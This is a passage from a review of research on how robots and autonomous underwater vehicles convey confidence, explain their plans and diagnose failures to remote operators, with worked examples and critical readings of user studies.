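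The model is a useful checklist for designers, but it places uncertainty at level 3, alongside predictions. A robot is often unsure about the present too, as the AUV is about its position. Adding levels also doesn't guarantee better decisions. A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research body, found that information about reasoning generally improved operators' performance but sometimes worsened it.

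### How a robot forms a belief

A robot has to calculate a probability before it can report how sure it is. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) uses a common method for this, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In the study, a simulated robot scouts buildings and recommends whether a human teammate should put on protective gear before going in.

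A POMDP describes the world as a set of possible states, such as "gunmen in the café" and "no gunmen in the café". It is partially observable because the robot can't see the true state and has to infer it from sensors that are sometimes wrong. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the robot's action. The model also includes the chance of each result of an action, the chance of each sensor reading in each state, and a reward, a score for how good a result is. In this case the reward is higher if the teammate stays healthy and lower if the search takes longer.

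The robot's belief is the probability it gives to each state. If the state itself isn't changing, the software updates the belief after each reading as follows, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent:

new belief in a state ∝ old belief in that state × chance of the reading in that state

Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot starts with a 20 per cent belief that there are gunmen in the café. According to its model, the camera detects gunmen 90 per cent of the time when they are there and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when they aren't. The microphone picks up hostile conversation 80 per cent of the time when gunmen are there and 10 per cent of the time when they aren't, and the two sensors err independently. If neither sensor detects anything, the robot's belief that the café is safe rises from 80 to 99.4 per cent. If the camera detects nothing but the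 microphone picks up hostile conversation, that belief rises only to 82.6 per cent.

The robot then compares the expected reward of each recommendation. If its designers gave enough weight to speed, it may still call the café safe when it is 82.6 per cent sure. The teammate might disagree, because putting the gear on and taking it off takes only about a minute, while an injury means starting the mission again. If the robot reports only "safe", without the probability, the teammate can't judge whether to wear the gear.

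The calculation can also go wrong without the robot detecting it. If the camera is broken and never detects anyone, its empty picture is worthless as evidence, and the hostile conversation should raise the chance of gunmen to 67 per cent. The robot still reports 82.6 per cent confidence that the café is safe, though an alert teammate could take the drop from 99.4 per cent as a warning.

### The reconnaissance experiments

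Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates that turn each part of the POMDP into English. A template for the robot's belief produces sentences such as "I am 67% confident about this assessment." Other templates cover what the sensors detected, how often a sensor fails, the likely result of entering, or the drawback of wearing the gear.

The researchers recruited 220 people online and analysed results from 202. Each participant carried out three missions with a simulated robot, searching eight buildings per mission. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without gear died, and the team had to search the whole town again. Half the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Each participant worked with one robot, which gave one of four kinds of message:

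- a recommendation only
- a recommendation with readings from the chemical sensor and camera, and advice about the gear
- a recommendation with readings from the chemical sensor, camera and microphone
- a recommendation with a confidence figure

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, reports results from 140 people for the same conditions, except the two-sensor message. Its averages are almost identical to those in the larger paper, so the participants seem to be largely the same and the results should not count as a replication. It also gives the robot's error rate, 16.7 per cent.

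The robot's error rate makes it possible to estimate how often participants followed good and bad advice. For example, participants who saw confidence figures followed 84.6 per cent of the faulty robot's recommendations and made 91.9 per cent of their decisions correctly. Both averages hold only if they followed about 80 of every 83 good recommendations and 5 of every 17 bad ones. These estimates, in the last two columns below, are approximate because participants who died had to repeat some buildings.

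| Message from the faulty robot | Trust (1–7) | Correct decisions | Missions completed | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 4.31 | 71.9% | 52.2% | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensors | 4.28 | 74.0% | 43.0% | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensors | 6.07 | 87.0% | 93.7% | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence figure | 6.15 | 91.9% | 97.0% | 96% | 28% |

Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. People who received only a recommendation did worse. They evidently learned that the robot made mistakes, but couldn't tell which recommendations were mistaken, so they rejected a lot of good advice as well.

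The two-sensor message didn't help because it gave participants no way to check the camera. Even a participant who realized the camera was unreliable might not have known whether a particular building was safe. The microphone provided independent evidence, and the confidence figure combined the readings. The message with the microphone reading and the one with the confidence figure did not differ significantly in effect. With the robot that was always right, none of the messages made a significant difference.

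Trust in the faulty robot rose almost to the level of trust in the perfect one (between 6.2 and 6.6 in the companion paper). Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the robot more because the extra information made it more useful. The estimates above support this explanation rather than overtrust, since people followed more of the robot's good advice and less of its bad. However, people who saw confidence figures also reported understanding how the robot made decisions, although a percentage does not explain this, and they would not have known to repair the camera.

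The differences are large, but the design weakens the comparison. The researchers tested the recommendation-only and two-sensor robots first and added the other two messages later, so the groups were recruited at different times. All 18 participants with incomplete data had worked with robots that gave explanations. If people who found the messages confusing were more likely to give up, the results overstate how much the explanations helped.

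### Estimating the chance of success

A confidence figure for the café concerns one building, but an operator may also want to know whether the robot can complete its whole task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call a robot's own assessment of this "machine self-confidence". They divide it into five questions: whether the robot has understood what the user wants, whether its world model fits reality, whether its planning method is good enough for the task, whether the likely results are acceptable, and how it has done on similar tasks before. The paper explains in detail how to assess the planning method and the likely results, and treats the other three as harder problems.

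To assess the likely results, the robot simulates the task many times and compares each result with the minimum that the user would accept. Let U be the average amount by which results exceed the minimum, counting zero for runs that fall short, and let L be the average shortfall, counted the same way. In its simplest form, the score is

confidence = (U − L) / (U + L)

It ranges from −1, when every run falls short, to +1, when every run exceeds the minimum.

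Suppose an AUV's operator wants at least 60 per cent of an area surveyed. In 80 of 100 simulations the vehicle covers 80 per cent of it, and in the other 20 it covers only 20 per cent. Then U is 0.8 × 20 = 16, L is 0.2 × 40 = 8, and the score is 0.33. If the 20 poor runs had each covered 55 per cent, L would be 1 and the score 0.88. The chance of an acceptable survey is 80 per cent in both cases. A lower score for worse failures makes sense, but an operator can't treat the score as a probability in the stopping rule.

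Conlon and colleagues tested robot confidence reports with 155 people recruited online. Participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, and the task ended if the robot fell into one. They could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abort. Before each task, the robot ran 100 simulations and could report the result as one of five confidence labels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw these reports, and others saw labels chosen at random. Everyone also did some tasks without a report.

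Significantly fewer tasks ended in a crater when the robot gave genuine confidence reports than when it gave none (p < .0001). People drove more themselves when the robot reported low confidence and let it drive more when it reported high confidence. Their trust ratings did not rise significantly. The statistical test of crater failures treats every task as independent, though each person did about eight, so it overstates the certainty of that result.

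Aborts also increased when the robot gave reports. People lost three points for an abort and five for a crater, so aborting was better than letting the robot drive only if the chance of failure was above 60 per cent. Conlon and colleagues do not report how many of the aborted tasks the robot would have finished, so the reduction in failures may have come with some unnecessary aborts. More worryingly, people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. They had little opportunity to check a label before acting on it, as is often true of remote operators.

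A forecast made before launch can also go out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir describe a robot that compares its measured position with its predictions every second. If the difference is surprising enough, the robot adds any newly detected obstacles to its world model and runs the simulations again. In a simulated test, its confidence fell when it met rough ground and dropped almost to zero when it met a wall. The comparison took 0.003 seconds, but a new round of simulations took 46 seconds on average, so designers have to decide how surprising a difference must be to trigger a new round. The only human supervisor in the demonstration was the first author, so it doesn't show whether these updates would help other operators.

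### Calibrated and overconfident estimates

A robot's confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds. Under the standard test given in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a robot should succeed in 80 per cent of the attempts for which it reports 80 per cent confidence.

A calibrated confidence figure can still be useless. Imagine 200 missions in which stopping a mission costs £20,000 and a failure costs £100,000, so the operator should stop whenever the chance of failure exceeds 20 per cent. Half the missions are easy and succeed 95 per cent of the time, while the other half are hard and succeed 60 per cent. The operator can't tell them apart and trusts the robot's figures.

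| Robot's estimates | Easy missions | Hard missions | What the operator does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated and informative | 95% | 60% | Stops the hard missions | £2.5 million |
| Calibrated but uninformative | 77.5% | 77.5% | Stops every mission | £4.0 million |
| Overconfident | 95% | 85% | Stops nothing | £4.5 million |

The overconfident robot does the most harm, but it is easier to fix than the uninformative one. It gives a lower figure for hard missions than for easy ones, so an operator who keeps records could learn that "85 per cent" means 60. Records would not help with the uninformative robot, because it reports 77.5 per cent for every mission.

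### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many newer robots have no explicit list of states and probabilities to report. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, usually after training on human demonstrations. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that imitating actions does not teach such a model whether its behaviour will succeed. Some models do assign probabilities to their possible next movements, but a model can assign a high probability to a movement and still fail at the task, for example by dropping a cup.

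Researchers have tried several ways to improve robots' confidence estimates. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that these models were miscalibrated, meaning that their confidence didn't match their success rates, and tested two lightweight corrections. One combines the model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, and the other rescales its confidence to fit past results. *VLAConf* (2026) scores how closely the network's internal activity resembles that in successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to convert the score into a probability. *CalVLA* trains the model to give higher confidence to successful attempts than to failed attempts at the same task. This addresses the problem of a robot whose confidence doesn't distinguish success from failure, but the paper acknowledges that ranking attempts correctly doesn't ensure calibration.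 The paper also doesn't show that it would help for an operator to step in when confidence is low.

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people without robotics training interpret task success rates. They recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and showed the rest 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator. For each task, participants saw some combination of the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and the same two facts about a similar task. They then watched the robot succeed or fail. The estimates shown were real test results, so they were more accurate than those most robots could produce.

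Only the estimated success rate improved participants' predictions, and with it they were right 61.9 per cent of the time. Always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate, since the robots succeeded at about 66 per cent of attempts on average. However, the measure is crude because the researchers inferred predictions from agreement with a statement about confidence and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure. When participants were most confident, the average success rate they had seen was only about 76 per cent, which suggests some of them expected too much.

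Descriptions of likely failures did not make participants more comfortable with the robot, but 63 per cent found the robot's own failure estimates useful and 71 per cent valued information about real failures from similar tasks. Such information can be useful without being reassuring, since learning that a robot may drop a vase is a good reason to watch it more closely. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) likewise recommends reducing overtrust by revealing the conditions under which a robot may fail. Its main concern is users who become too trusting after many uneventful uses, while the robot's hardware wears out or its software changes. A confidence figure calibrated at delivery may be wrong by then, and single-session experiments can't detect the problem.

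## How can a robot explain its plan?

If an underwater vehicle reports a 95 per cent chance of finishing its survey, its operator may still not know why it has started to climb. To decide whether to interrupt, the operator also needs to know what the vehicle will do next and why it chose that action over others.

The reasons for a robot's plan can be hard to extract. Vehicle software switches between behaviours such as surveying, travelling and avoiding obstacles, and its developers keep adding new ones, so an explanation system written for one version soon goes out of date. Researchers have tried asking a human expert for the reasons, training a second program to imitate the vehicle's software, and working out which facts the operator is missing.

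### An expert's commentary

MIRIAM, the chat interface that explained the spiralling vehicle, runs alongside SeeTrack, a commercial display that shows each vehicle's predicted path on a map. To build MIRIAM's explanations, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues showed an expert videos of missions on SeeTrack and asked for a running commentary on what the vehicle was doing and why.

The decision tree built from the commentary starts with an event and branches into possible reasons for it. For an upward spiral, the upper branches are getting a GPS fix and moving to the safe depth. Lower branches add detail, such as that a fix at the start of a survey improves data quality.

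When the operator asks a "why" question, MIRIAM works out which vehicle and event they mean, even if they write only "it". It then finds the event in the tree and checks the possible reasons against the mission's history and current status. It gives each remaining reason a confidence level and uses a template to turn the result into a sentence.

For a "why not" question, such as why the vehicle isn't visiting a target in its plan, MIRIAM looks for the rule or procedure that prevents it. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research on other software in which "why" and "why not" answers both improved understanding, but only "why" answers raised trust.

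Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used fixed templates because their customers, including the military and energy companies, didn't want the wording to vary. The researchers were also wary of words such as "likely" and "probable", since informal feedback suggested that these might reduce confidence in the reporting system. But an operator ought to have less confidence in an uncertain report, so this isn't necessarily a reason to avoid such words.

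This method needs no access to the vehicle's code, so it could also describe software nobody can read, such as a neural network. The expert comes from the same group as the operators, so the reasons will probably be in terms they use. But the reasons are the expert's interpretation and may not be why the software acted. The tree also covers only what the expert thought to mention. If it lists two harmless reasons for a climb and leaves out a leak, the operator may think a leaking vehicle is climbing to get a position fix. When the developers add a new behaviour, someone has to narrate the vehicle's actions again.

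### A simple model that imitates the software

A program can learn from records of what the vehicle did instead of from an expert's commentary. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) describes a surrogate model, a simple model trained to predict what more complicated software will do. An expert still helped at the start by outlining how the vehicle chooses between behaviours, so the researchers knew what data to collect.

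Ten simulated missions produced 5,056 records. Each record contained five facts about the vehicle: whether it had a plan ready, its current objective, its type of progress, whether the objective had stayed the same, and whether it had found an obstacle. Each also listed the vehicle's behaviour at that moment: waiting, travelling, surveying, holding position, travelling on a revised route, or avoiding an obstacle. The surrogate had to predict the behaviour from the five facts.

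A decision tree with at most 15 end points was right 89.8 per cent of the time, and a neural network 89.9 per cent. Gavriilidis and colleagues chose the tree because a person can read its branches. The nearly identical scores suggest that a more complex model wouldn't have helped much. The researchers suspect that the vehicle's software depends on some internal state that wasn't among the five facts given to the models, which would limit any model's accuracy.

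Turning a branch into words is fairly simple. Suppose the vehicle leaves its track, and the tree reaches "avoiding an obstacle" because the answer to "Was an obstacle found?" is yes. The software stores the behaviour, its cause and the time, then produces a sentence such as "The vehicle is avoiding an obstacle that it found on its route." To choose which facts to mention, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which estimate how much each fact moved the model's prediction from its baseline. The operator can also ask "what if" questions. The software changes one fact, such as the presence of the obstacle, and reports which behaviour the tree then predicts.

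The researchers then tested the tree with two uncrewed surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, where it predicted 99 per cent of 1,331 records correctly. This result isn't directly comparable with the simulation's, because the river trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours that the tree had confused with others in simulation. The simulated records were also only about 2.7 seconds apart on average, and if the river records were similarly spaced, most of them probably came from the middle of a long stretch of one behaviour. Those are easy to predict, but an operator is more likely to ask for an explanation when the behaviour changes. In all the remaining errors on the river, the tree confused travelling and surveying, which the researchers attribute to an input that didn't fully mark the switch between them. A similar error in simulation produced a false explanation.

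Both figures measure how often the tree identified the right behaviour, which it can do even when its explanations contain reasons that the vehicle's software never used. Gavriilidis and colleagues had evaluated the explanations only informally at that stage.

In the doctoral thesis *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, Gavriilidis (2025) extended the work to language models and judged that both they and the surrogates approximated the vehicle's autonomy satisfactorily. Gavriilidis also compared explanations written by language models with templates, and evaluated users' preferences among causal, counterfactual ("what if") and contrastive ("why this rather than that") explanations. Some styles improved situation awareness more than others, so a good explanation depends on its style as well as on an accurate surrogate.

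### The fact that the operator is missing

A correct reason can still be useless to an operator who already knows it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, criticise earlier planning software for delivering a "soliloquy", in which the robot justifies its plan using its own model and ignores what the listener believes. They argue that people need an explanation when their model of the task differs from the robot's, and that the explanation should give the differences that matter.

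Their method works with two models, the robot's and the one it attributes to the operator. Each is a list of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and what every action requires, changes and costs. The robot's plan is the cheapest one in its own model. If the same plan is also the cheapest in the operator's model, there is nothing to explain. Otherwise, the software looks for a set of corrections E, all taken from the robot's model, that makes the following true:

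cost of the robot's plan in (operator's model + E) = cost of the cheapest plan in (operator's model + E)

Chakraborti and colleagues call the smallest such set a minimally complete explanation. To find it, the software starts from the operator's model, makes one correction at a time and replans after each.

Suppose an operator expects an inspection robot to take a 4-minute route through a corridor to a pump room, but it sets off on a 9-minute detour. The robot's map, unlike the operator's, shows that the corridor is blocked, a storeroom is full of rubble, and a door to the roof is open.

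| What the robot tells the operator | Fastest route the operator now expects | Does the detour make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Corridor, 4 minutes | No |
| "The storeroom is full of rubble" | Corridor, 4 minutes | No |
| "The roof door is open" | Corridor, 4 minutes | No |
| "The corridor is blocked" | Detour, 9 minutes | Yes |

The software needs to mention only one of the three facts. If the operator also believed in a 6-minute route through a loading bay, not knowing that the bay had flooded, the software would have to mention both the corridor and the bay. The search gets slow when the models differ in many ways, because 20 differences can form more than a million combinations.

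The method also assumes that the operator can plan as well as the robot can. Once they know the corridor is blocked, they have to work out that the detour is the next best route, which is easy with two routes but may not be with 20.

The shortest explanation can leave the operator with a mistaken idea of what the robot's actions do. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. Its tucking action does both. The operator knows neither requirement and thinks that tucking moves only the arm. To justify the plan "pick up the block, tuck, drive, put it down", the robot needs to tell the operator only that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the operator later learns that driving also requires a lowered body, the plan will look wrong again, because they still don't know that tucking lowers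 it. A longer explanation, which the researchers call minimally monotonic, prevents this by including every fact that could later undermine the plan's justification.

Several explanations may also tie for the fewest facts. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, cites research in which users valued some of these explanations more than others, even though they were equivalent in theory. Counting facts therefore doesn't show which one an operator will find most helpful.

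### The search-and-rescue studies

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas in a mock search-and-rescue mission, in a study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. A robot explores a damaged building while a commander outside has a map from before the disaster. Rubble may have blocked some routes, and new ones may have opened.

In the first study, 22 participants played the robot. Each explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve participants had to show that the route was possible and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between that map and the robot's. The other ten had to show the same thing with as little information as possible, and they mostly marked only the smallest set of differences needed to do so.

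People can produce this kind of explanation, but the researchers had told participants to mark changes on the map, so the study doesn't show that they would do so unprompted. More participants agreed that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the route with a particular alternative or discussed its cost. Others left out facts that the teammate could infer from what the robot had already done. For example, someone who has just watched a robot drive down a corridor can infer that the corridor is clear.

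In the second study, 27 participants played the commander in a game. They saw a map and the robot's route, and judged whether the route was the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could skip a map without penalty, and their scores determined a bonus of up to $10. The explanation contained either all the differences between the maps, the smallest sufficient set, or only the differences that affected the robot's own route.

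Participants who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, whichever kind they received. With the first two kinds, however, the correct answer was always "best available", so someone who took any explanation as a sign of a good route would have done well. The third kind is a better test because on four or five of the 12 maps (the paper gives both figures), it showed only that the route was workable. Participants generally recognised this. The game contained no impossible routes, so it couldn't show whether an explanation helps a commander catch a bad plan.

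Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the game. But everyone could ask for explanations, so there was no comparison group, and trust may have increased just because participants kept seeing that the robot's routes always worked.

### When the robot misjudges what the operator knows

The method depends on the robot having a good model of the operator. The 2017 paper assumes the robot already has this model, but acknowledges that a real robot would have to learn it. In the published version of their user studies, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues defend the assumption for search and rescue, where a team starts with a shared blueprint of the building. That is reasonable at the start of a mission, but an hour later the commander may have heard about a collapsed staircase over the radio or forgotten something the robot reported, and the robot's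 model would not include either change.

Suppose the robot wrongly assumes that the operator knows the loading bay is flooded, so it reports only that the corridor is blocked. The operator now expects the 6-minute route through the bay, sees the robot take 9 minutes, and may suspect a fault. The explanation is still complete according to the robot's calculation. Wrongly assuming that the operator doesn't know about the flood does less harm, since the robot only repeats what the operator already knows, but on a slow acoustic link the repetition can delay a more important message.

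*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, makes clear that the model in question is the person's estimate of the robot's model, which is easy to confuse with the person's own view of the world. An operator who knows that a corridor is clear, but also knows that the robot has it marked as blocked, will understand why the robot takes a detour. They need a way to correct the robot's map rather than an explanation.

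Model reconciliation helps little in that case, because it corrects only the person's model, not the robot's. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) explicitly assumes that the robot takes its own model to be correct, since it would already have updated a model it knew to be wrong. The paper adds that an explanation may reveal an error in the robot's model. For example, if the robot mistakes a shadow for rubble and says the corridor is blocked, an operator with a camera view knows where to look, but an operator without one may believe the robot.

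Even when a robot has the right facts, it needs words to explain them. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) assumes that the names in the robot's models have a meaning in English, so that the robot represents a missing object as a green mug rather than an "object blob". An underwater vehicle that has avoided an unidentified sonar contact can't meet that condition well.

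Researchers have proposed several ways to handle uncertainty about the operator, such as finding an explanation that works for every model the operator might plausibly have. In the pump-room example, a robot that isn't sure whether the operator knows about the flood would mention both the corridor and the bay. The message gets longer as the robot's uncertainty grows. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) considers the harder case in which the robot doesn't know the human's model at all.

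A robot can also let the operator ask about the alternative they have in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a question such as "Why not take the corridor?" into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner can then look for a plan that uses the corridor and compare it with the original. It might find no such plan, or one that takes 25 minutes because the robot would have to clear the rubble first. The robot no longer needs to guess what the operator expected, but the operator has to think of the right question and have time to ask it.

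That makes the method better suited to planning a mission than to dealing with an unexpected climb. Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots*, are developing a planning tool that helps operators specify a mission, explains the resulting plan and lets them explore alternatives. They illustrate it with an example conversation, which shows how the tool works but not whether operators make better plans with it.

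### Showing intentions without words

For many plans, a line on a map is quicker to understand than a sentence. SeeTrack's predicted path shows where an underwater vehicle should go, and the search-and-rescue game drew the robot's route through a series of waypoints. A preview of the next action can be even simpler, such as a marker where the vehicle will surface, with a countdown. The operator can check the vehicle's position against the preview without asking a question.

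A robot's movements can also show what it plans to do. Engineers call motion legible if an observer can tell early where the robot is heading, for example because it swings towards the left-hand door well before it needs to. This helps someone watching the robot much more than an operator who receives its position once a minute.

The search-and-rescue game offers some evidence about when people will accept a robot's route without an explanation. Sometimes the robot took the route that looked best on the commander's outdated map, which researchers call an explicable plan. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, but considerably less often than when the route looked wrong to them. The paper bases these rates on 447 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each would produce only 324, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

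Explicable plans, which did what the commander expected, needed no explanation but had an average cost of 16. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 facts to explain, while compromise plans cost 8.5 and took one fact. These averages don't come from identical sets of maps, so they only roughly show how much predictability adds to a plan's cost. Compromise plans were closer to what the commander expected, but they prompted explanation requests about as often as the robot's best plans did. If an operator is going to ask anyway, the robot might as well use its best plan.

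A predicted path can also mislead operators if software ashore calculates it from the uploaded plan. The path then shows what the vehicle should do under that plan, and does not change when the vehicle revises its decision about a GPS fix. The vehicle has to send an update before the display can show its current plan, but a short code for "surfacing for a fix" would be enough to redraw the path.

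A line also can't show why the vehicle chose that route. *Self-explainable robots in remote environments*, by Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues, describes a system that learns from demonstrations how to inspect a remote area and explains the robot's behaviour with both images and words. Images suit inspections, where the reason for stopping is largely something the robot has seen. There is very little evidence, though, on whether showing a robot's intentions without words reduces unnecessary aborts by remote operators.

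### How much should the robot say?

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues describe the length of an explanation by its soundness, which is the amount of detail in each reason, and its completeness, which is the number of possible reasons it gives. (In model reconciliation, "complete" instead means that the explanation is enough to make the plan look best.) "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" has low soundness. Adding "at the start of the survey to improve the quality of the data gathered" raises it. Listing the move to the safe depth as a second possible reason raises completeness.

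Neither term guarantees that the explanation is true. A detailed reason can be wrong, and a long list can omit the actual cause.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested three combinations of detail and number of reasons in an online study with 21 specialists in software for underwater vehicles, including operators, developers and engineers. Each person watched three videos of the mission display with a chat beside it. One group of seven saw several detailed reasons, another saw only the most likely reason in detail, and the third saw several brief reasons. The researchers did not test giving a single brief reason because they thought it would tell operators too little.

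| Average rating | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading (1–7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust in the vehicle | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

Giving several brief reasons led to significantly higher ratings of understanding than either alternative. The differences in trust and in whether the explanations were worth reading were not statistically significant.

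The videos suggest why a single reason did worse. In one, the most likely reason changed between the operator's first question and the second. People who had seen the whole list already knew about the second possibility, but to those given only one reason, the system seemed inconsistent. The researchers think this may also explain their lower trust. Someone deciding whether to stop the vehicle should want to know about the alternatives.

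The groups are small, and the researchers apparently treated each person's three sets of ratings as if they came from three people. The reported test statistics are too high for 21 independent scores that overlap this much. Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the vehicle would do, so a short explanation may have felt clearer because it left out the difficult parts.

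The participants also knew a lot already, rating their understanding of how these vehicles work at 6.2 out of 7 on average before the study. An expert doesn't need to be told why a vehicle takes a position fix before a survey, but a novice might. The researchers make a similar point when they compare their results with an earlier study of a song recommender, in which people without special training understood the system best when explanations were both detailed and complete. Even among the specialists, the advantage of several brief reasons might not last, since by the third video the group that saw one detailed reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work.

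Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, tested length and timing with 60 students who had never operated a robot remotely. The students guided a telepresence robot, essentially a screen and cameras on wheels, through a mock clinic. It drove itself until it met an obstacle, then told the student how to steer around it. Everyone tried three versions:

- **Detailed, step by step:** "Turn left 90 degrees", then "Move forward", with each instruction arriving after the student had completed the last
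- **Brief, step by step:** "Turn left and move forward", and so on
- **Brief, all at once:** "Turn left, then turn right and then right again and finally turn left"

Half the students had a limit of 70 seconds for each obstacle. For them, brief and detailed steps produced no significant difference, though the researchers had expected brief steps to work best. Both were clearly better than getting everything at once. Without a time limit, students had fewer collisions and made fewer wrong moves with detailed steps than with brief ones, but they didn't trust the robot significantly more or finish significantly faster.

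The timing of the messages therefore seems to have mattered more than their length. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the all-at-once version arrived earlier and never mentioned moving forward. The messages were also steering directions without reasons, so the results apply more to guiding someone who is driving a robot than to explaining a plan to someone who is watching one.

An operator who is only watching also needs the explanation at a useful moment. MIRIAM explains a behaviour only when someone asks, and an operator who hasn't noticed the climb won't ask about it. Kumar and colleagues cite a search-and-rescue study comparing robots that always explained themselves, explained on request, made the information available to look up, or never explained. The best strategy was to volunteer explanations in moderation.

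## How can a robot find and state the cause of a failure?

When a robot can no longer carry out its plan, the operator needs to know what went wrong. The software has to detect the failure, diagnose its cause and describe that cause to the operator, and it can make mistakes at any of these steps.

Suppose a wheeled robot sets off to photograph a pressure gauge at a gas plant, but its battery is weak and it slows to a stop 20 metres short of the gauge. The software might miss the failure, for example if it counts the task as done once the robot has taken a photograph, even if the gauge isn't in it. It might detect the failure but attribute it to an obstacle because the error came from the navigation program. The operator would then send someone to remove an obstacle that isn't there. Or the software might correctly identify the weak battery but report only that the robot could not follow its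 path, which could lead to the same wasted trip.

Several other kinds of fault could stop the robot in the same place:

| Kind of failure | Possible cause | Evidence for it | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Mud on the laser scanner | The scanner reports an obstacle that the camera doesn't show | Cleaning the scanner |
| Planning | A van blocks the only permitted route | Scanner and camera both show the van | Moving the van or permitting a detour |
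| Mechanical | A wheel has jammed | The motor draws current but the wheel doesn't turn | Sending a technician |
| Power | The battery is nearly flat | The voltage fell as the robot slowed | Recharging the battery |
| Communication | The radio link has dropped | Every reading stopped updating at the same moment | Waiting or restoring the link |

One fault can look like another. A weak battery may slow the robot so much that the navigation program aborts, which looks like a planning failure. If the link drops, the robot may seem to have stopped even though it has photographed the gauge and started back.

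### From the failed action to its cause

Many robots run on a behaviour tree, which records the action that failed. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, point out that knowing which action failed often isn't enough to help the robot. For example, a robot may fail to pick up a screw because the screw is out of reach or because something is blocking the camera. A helper needs to know the cause to decide whether to move the screws closer or clear the view.

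The researchers added "assumption checkers" to the tree. These test conditions the robot relies on, such as whether its camera is still sending new images. When a check fails, the robot can report the problem before it attempts an action that would probably fail.

In an online study, 186 people each watched three videos of a robot packing gearbox parts. With the checkers, the robot reported the violated assumption before the failure, rather than reporting the failed action afterwards. Participants rated the robot with checkers as more intelligent and trustworthy, and its explanations as clearer and better timed. Those explanations both came earlier and included the cause, so the study can't show how much each difference affected the ratings. Engineers added the checkers by hand, so the robot can only report problems the engineers anticipated.

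### When a robot can't find a path

A motion planner works out how a robot can move without hitting anything. *LLM3* (2024) notes that, by default, a planner reports only whether it found a path. Many planners search by trying random positions and can't prove in finite time that no path exists. "No path found" may therefore mean that something is in the way or that the planner needed more time.

A partial remedy is to run separate checks after a failure. *LLM3* checks whether the arm can reach its target and whether it would collide with something on the way. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) describes software that extracts such details from the planner and inserts them into a sentence template. The resulting message names the failed action, the arm involved, and the collision or reach problem.

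Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, go further by certifying that no path exists and identifying the obstacles responsible. They treat each posture of a robot arm as a point in a space with one dimension per joint. For each posture q, their software calculates d(q), the distance from the arm to the nearest obstacle:

- d(q) > 0: the arm is clear of every obstacle
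- d(q) = 0: the arm is touching an obstacle
- d(q) < 0: the arm and an obstacle overlap

The software traces the surface where d(q) = 0 and records which obstacle produces each part of it. If this surface completely separates the starting posture from the goal, every path between them involves a collision, and the obstacles that form the surface explain the failure. In the paper's simplest example, two round obstacles block an arm with two joints, and removing either one opens a path.

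The calculation took seconds for arms with four joints and up to four minutes for arms with five. Many working arms, including the one in the gearbox study, have six or seven. The software can also miss a narrow gap if it traces the surface coarsely, so an operator should treat "no path exists" with some care if the robot has only just failed to fit.

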